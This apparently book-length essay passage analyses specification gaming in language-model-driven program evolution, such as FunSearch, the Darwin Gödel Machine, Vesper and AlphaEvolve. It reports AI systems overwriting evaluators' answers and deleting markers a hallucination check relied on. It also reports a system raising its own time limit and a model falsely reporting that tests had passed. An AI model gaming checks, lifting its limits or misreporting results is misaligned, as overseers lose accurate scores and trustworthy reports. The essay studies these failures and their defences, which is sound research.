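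A computer can check exactly whether a set contains three points on a line and then count its points, so the metric in this problem is the goal itself. But the developers still saw exploits in their work with FunSearch. One of them, Alex Novikov, told Dharna and colleagues that asking a language model for executable code seems "particularly prone to reward hacking", probably more so than evolving more restricted objects. Some programs altered the data they received or returned a type of value that the scoring code was not written to handle. In one case, FunSearch located the correct answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match.

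Sims's creatures could exploit errors in the simulated physics, but they could not change the formula for speed. A program runs on a computer, often the same one as its evaluator, and can change anything there that the designer has not protected. GenProg's random patches, made without a language model, deleted a file of correct answers. A language model can also draw on patterns in how people usually write such software. Some of FunSearch's programs called functions that the model had guessed from the names of software libraries, which random mutation would be very unlikely to do.

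These exploits are a reason not to blame the metric, because even a perfect formula gives a false score if a program tampers with the calculation. They are still specification faults in the broad sense, and the remedy is to isolate the evaluator.

Dharna and colleagues also describe The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes papers about them. Its developers limited each experiment to two hours. When one experiment ran out of time, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it made its script launch itself repeatedly until it crashed.

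Selection over generations cannot easily explain this, because no earlier versions had left more offspring by running longer. The strategy probably came from the language model's training, since programmers often raise a time limit when a job needs longer. People who think gaming is relative to intention would point out that whether doing so is wrong depends on why the limit is there. The developers meant the limit as a constraint, but it was in code that the system could edit, where it looked like any other setting.

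### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They evolved coding agents, each made up of a language model and the software around it, such as its prompts, editing tools and procedure for tackling a problem. The agents rewrote this software while the language model stayed fixed.

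The archive starts with one simple agent. In each iteration, the system picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on a few coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Every agent that still runs and can edit code enters the archive, and even low scorers have some chance of becoming parents.

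The first agent solved 20% of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used from SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real Python projects. After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. The team ran a separate search on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, and then tested the evolved agents in other conditions.

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
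|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Evolved and tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, then given Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, then given o3-mini as its model | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Zhang and colleagues take the results on unfamiliar benchmarks as evidence of general skill. This is convincing for the agent evolved on SWE-bench, which gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, almost as much as the 16.5 points gained by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Tricks that exploited flaws in SWE-bench's tests would hardly have helped with different exercises. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. Differences between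 the tasks could explain this gap without gaming, because SWE-bench often requires changes to several files and Polyglot mostly involves one. Swapping the language model is a weaker check, since an exploit of the benchmark could work with any model.

Overall, selection on an imperfect proxy produced better coding agents here, contrary to the claim that strong optimisation normally ruins the goal. The experiment also partly supports the critics of fixed objectives. Twice in the best agent's lineage, an agent scored lower than its parent before its descendants improved, and a version of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse. But the system still used benchmark scores to choose parents from the archive that preserved these lower-scoring ancestors, so the search still had an objective.

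Successors have reached higher scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used the archive to decide what to change. Its agents compare their own attempts at several tasks, or compare an attempt with one by an agent from another lineage. This raised one language model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 56.7% for an earlier successor that used a different language model.

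### The hallucination study

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use evolution to fix a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its output without using the tool. In one case it reported that tests had passed, although it had never run them.

To detect this, the agent's software added special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Each agent's final score was its average over three tasks. On each task, it could score up to 1 for avoiding such imitations and, if there were none, up to 2 for also using tools every time it called the model.

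In 150 iterations, the search produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, and later versions removed imitated tool calls from the model's output. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the model still hallucinated. This agent had stopped writing the markers that the check relied on, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could not detect the hallucinations.

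An agent that really fixed the fault would also have scored 2.0, so the measure ranked the exploit level with a full fix and above an honest partial one. Zhang and colleagues relate the result to Strathern's version of Goodhart's law and to earlier arguments that optimising a number often has bad effects. The result fits the faulty-specification view at least as well, because the check relied on evidence that the agents themselves recorded. They could not have deleted the markers if software outside their reach had kept the records.

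The agent may have got around the check by accident. It replaced the markers with a tidier format for recording the same events, an ordinary change for a programmer to make. Selection would have favoured the change whether or not the language model had predicted its effect on the score.

### Hiding the checks

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They found that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the code, but they give no rates. Unlike random mutation, a language model can read a test and write code to defeat it. Hiding the test prevents this, but a change can still exploit the test by chance and selection will then preserve it.

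Better figures come from AIDE², a system whose research agents rewrite their own software. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* notes that the system keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often its agents gamed a different kind of task, writing faster code for graphics processors. The rate was 55% for the first agent, 39% for a later one and 32% for one later still. It was also 39% for an agent designed by people.

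Selection made the agents less likely to game a task they had not been selected on, though the last agent still gamed it almost a third of the time. The decline is evidence against a general rule that more optimisation leads to more gaming. One plausible explanation is that tricks which raised only the visible score did not survive the hidden evaluation, but the paper could not identify which rewrites caused the change.

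Other systems use hidden tests too. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes 5,758 machine-learning tasks in which the agent sees the training data but not the answers or the evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, because agents can game a fixed criterion. It adopts a new evaluator only after comparing it with a source of truth independent of any evaluator, so somebody still has to supply correct judgements from outside the loop.

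### Screening candidates before they become parents

Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, looks for exploits during the search. After the evaluator scores a program, a second language model reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents. Without it, a single exploit with a huge score could repeatedly be the favoured parent.

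They tested Vesper on circle packing, in which a program has to fit 26 circles into a unit square and maximise the sum of their radii. The best human result was 2.634. When they switched the screening off, some programs recorded scores above ten billion, although no real packing can score more than about 2.88. The areas of the circles add up to at most 1, which limits the sum of the 26 radii to √(26/π).

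The screening model flagged 7.8% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex, the stronger of two OpenAI models, and 16.6% when that model could consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none by the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. This would fit Krakovna and colleagues' prediction about better algorithms, but the comparison covered only two models on one task, with two runs in each condition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, warns that such rates depend on the task and on the software around the model. Vesper's figures are an example, since access to the database more than doubled the rate for the same model.

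It is also unclear how much the screening helped. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the stronger model's results, but their scores do not show this. The best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without screening. With the database, the screened runs did slightly worse, at 2.63110 against 2.63599. For the unscreened runs, they discarded every score above 3 afterwards. The cheaper model did worse with screening, probably because the inspections used part of a fixed budget and found nothing.

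Discarding high scores was safe here because geometry rules out any sum above 2.88, although an exploit that reported 2.7 would have got through. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a task with no such limit, a search for cheap ways to send data between cloud computers. The researchers read some of the winning programs and found that they used the evaluator's own functions to choose their answers. Genuine solutions scored up to about 0.01 and gamed ones typically above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This removes most of the exploits, but it would also remove any genuine solution that scored that high.

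### Evaluators that check the whole task

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured gaming on a larger scale. They examined 600 runs, 40 for each of three search methods on each of five tasks, all using the language model GPT-5 mini. They checked whether the best program from each run had really performed its task, in most cases by running it again.

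| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Best programs that failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between cloud computers | A plan that sent nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between cloud computers | A plan that misstated its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Answering requests to a language model | A server that answered 2% of the requests | 22 of 120 |
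| Packing circles in a square | No invalid results | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | No invalid results | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks checked that each result was valid before scoring it. The search methods and the language model were the same throughout, so the strength of the search cannot explain why only some tasks had exploits. This favours faulty specification as the explanation, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the validity checks.

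The same results show why weak evaluators become more dangerous as the search gets larger. Only 2.5% of the runs on transaction scheduling ended in an exploit. But researchers usually report the best of many runs, and an exploit that scores five times as much as a legitimate program will always rank above it. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 40 runs ends in an exploit is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. In this study, exploits had inflated the results of two of the three methods. Selection also spreads exploits within a run. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

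Exploits can therefore mislead researchers about how well their methods work. For one method, the best evolved scheduler appeared to be 5.06 times as good as the best program the language model wrote without evolution. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploits and gave both approaches the same amount of computing, the ratio was 1.02.

In circle packing, Oved and colleagues found no exploits in 120 runs, while Vesper's programs scored ten billion. Both studies used the sum of radii as the score, so the metric itself cannot explain the difference. Vesper used a stronger model, and its agents worked in a folder that also held the evaluation code. An exact metric seems to need an evaluator that checks the result and that the candidates cannot access. Proof checkers are hard to game because they meet both conditions.

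A missing check can allow more than one exploit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which data a language model should keep in a limited memory. The search produced two quite different exploits. The evaluator had not checked that the amount of data kept matched the limit, and the researchers traced both exploits mainly to this omission. They added the check, rejected one run's final program, and reported an earlier one instead.

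### People who revise the goal

AlphaEvolve is a later Google DeepMind system of the same kind as FunSearch, but it can evolve much larger programs. It has improved on a method of multiplying matrices that had been the best known for more than 50 years. The user gives it a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that it cannot edit.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Before each search, a language model checked the set-up for known exploits. This caught many common loopholes, but new exploits still often emerged during the search. One mathematician said that often, when the search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". One program returned a custom list for which "length" had a different meaning, so the unedited evaluation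 function measured it wrongly.

The study does not count these cases, but most of its authors work for the company that built AlphaEvolve and had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The inspection takes place before the search starts and relies on patterns the developers have already seen, whereas Vesper's second model reads each new program.

The mathematicians coped by starting with short trial runs, looking at the results, changing the evaluation function and running the search again. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", because users were working out what they wanted as well as how to express it. In one discussion, a user wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. The search made no progress because nearly complete solutions earned no credit. The user hesitated to reward them, since cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from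 cutting them all. A developer suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

Suppose, for illustration, that the score is minus the number of planes, minus 10 for each missed edge. Six planes that cut every edge score −6, five planes that miss ten edges score −105, and five that miss one edge score −15. Missing fewer edges raises the score, but no incomplete solution can beat the complete one with six planes.

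This way of working gives some support to the view that what counts as gaming depends on what people intended. The mathematicians could not have written a complete specification at the start, because they learned part of what they wanted only by seeing results. But nobody had to revise a goal to know that a list with a false length was a cheat, because the intention was clear from the start and the evaluation function had failed to capture it.

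Inspecting results can also improve a search that is not gaming its metric. FunSearch evolves readable programs, which show how a solution works, and its team noticed that one program gave the same priority to points that differed only by a certain rearrangement of their coordinates. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry and soon found much larger ones.

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems in the early 1980s, also relied on people. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. An AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so nobody can check them all this way. The mathematicians mostly judged programs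 by charts of the scores and pictures of the results, so they could miss an exploit that produced a convincing picture.
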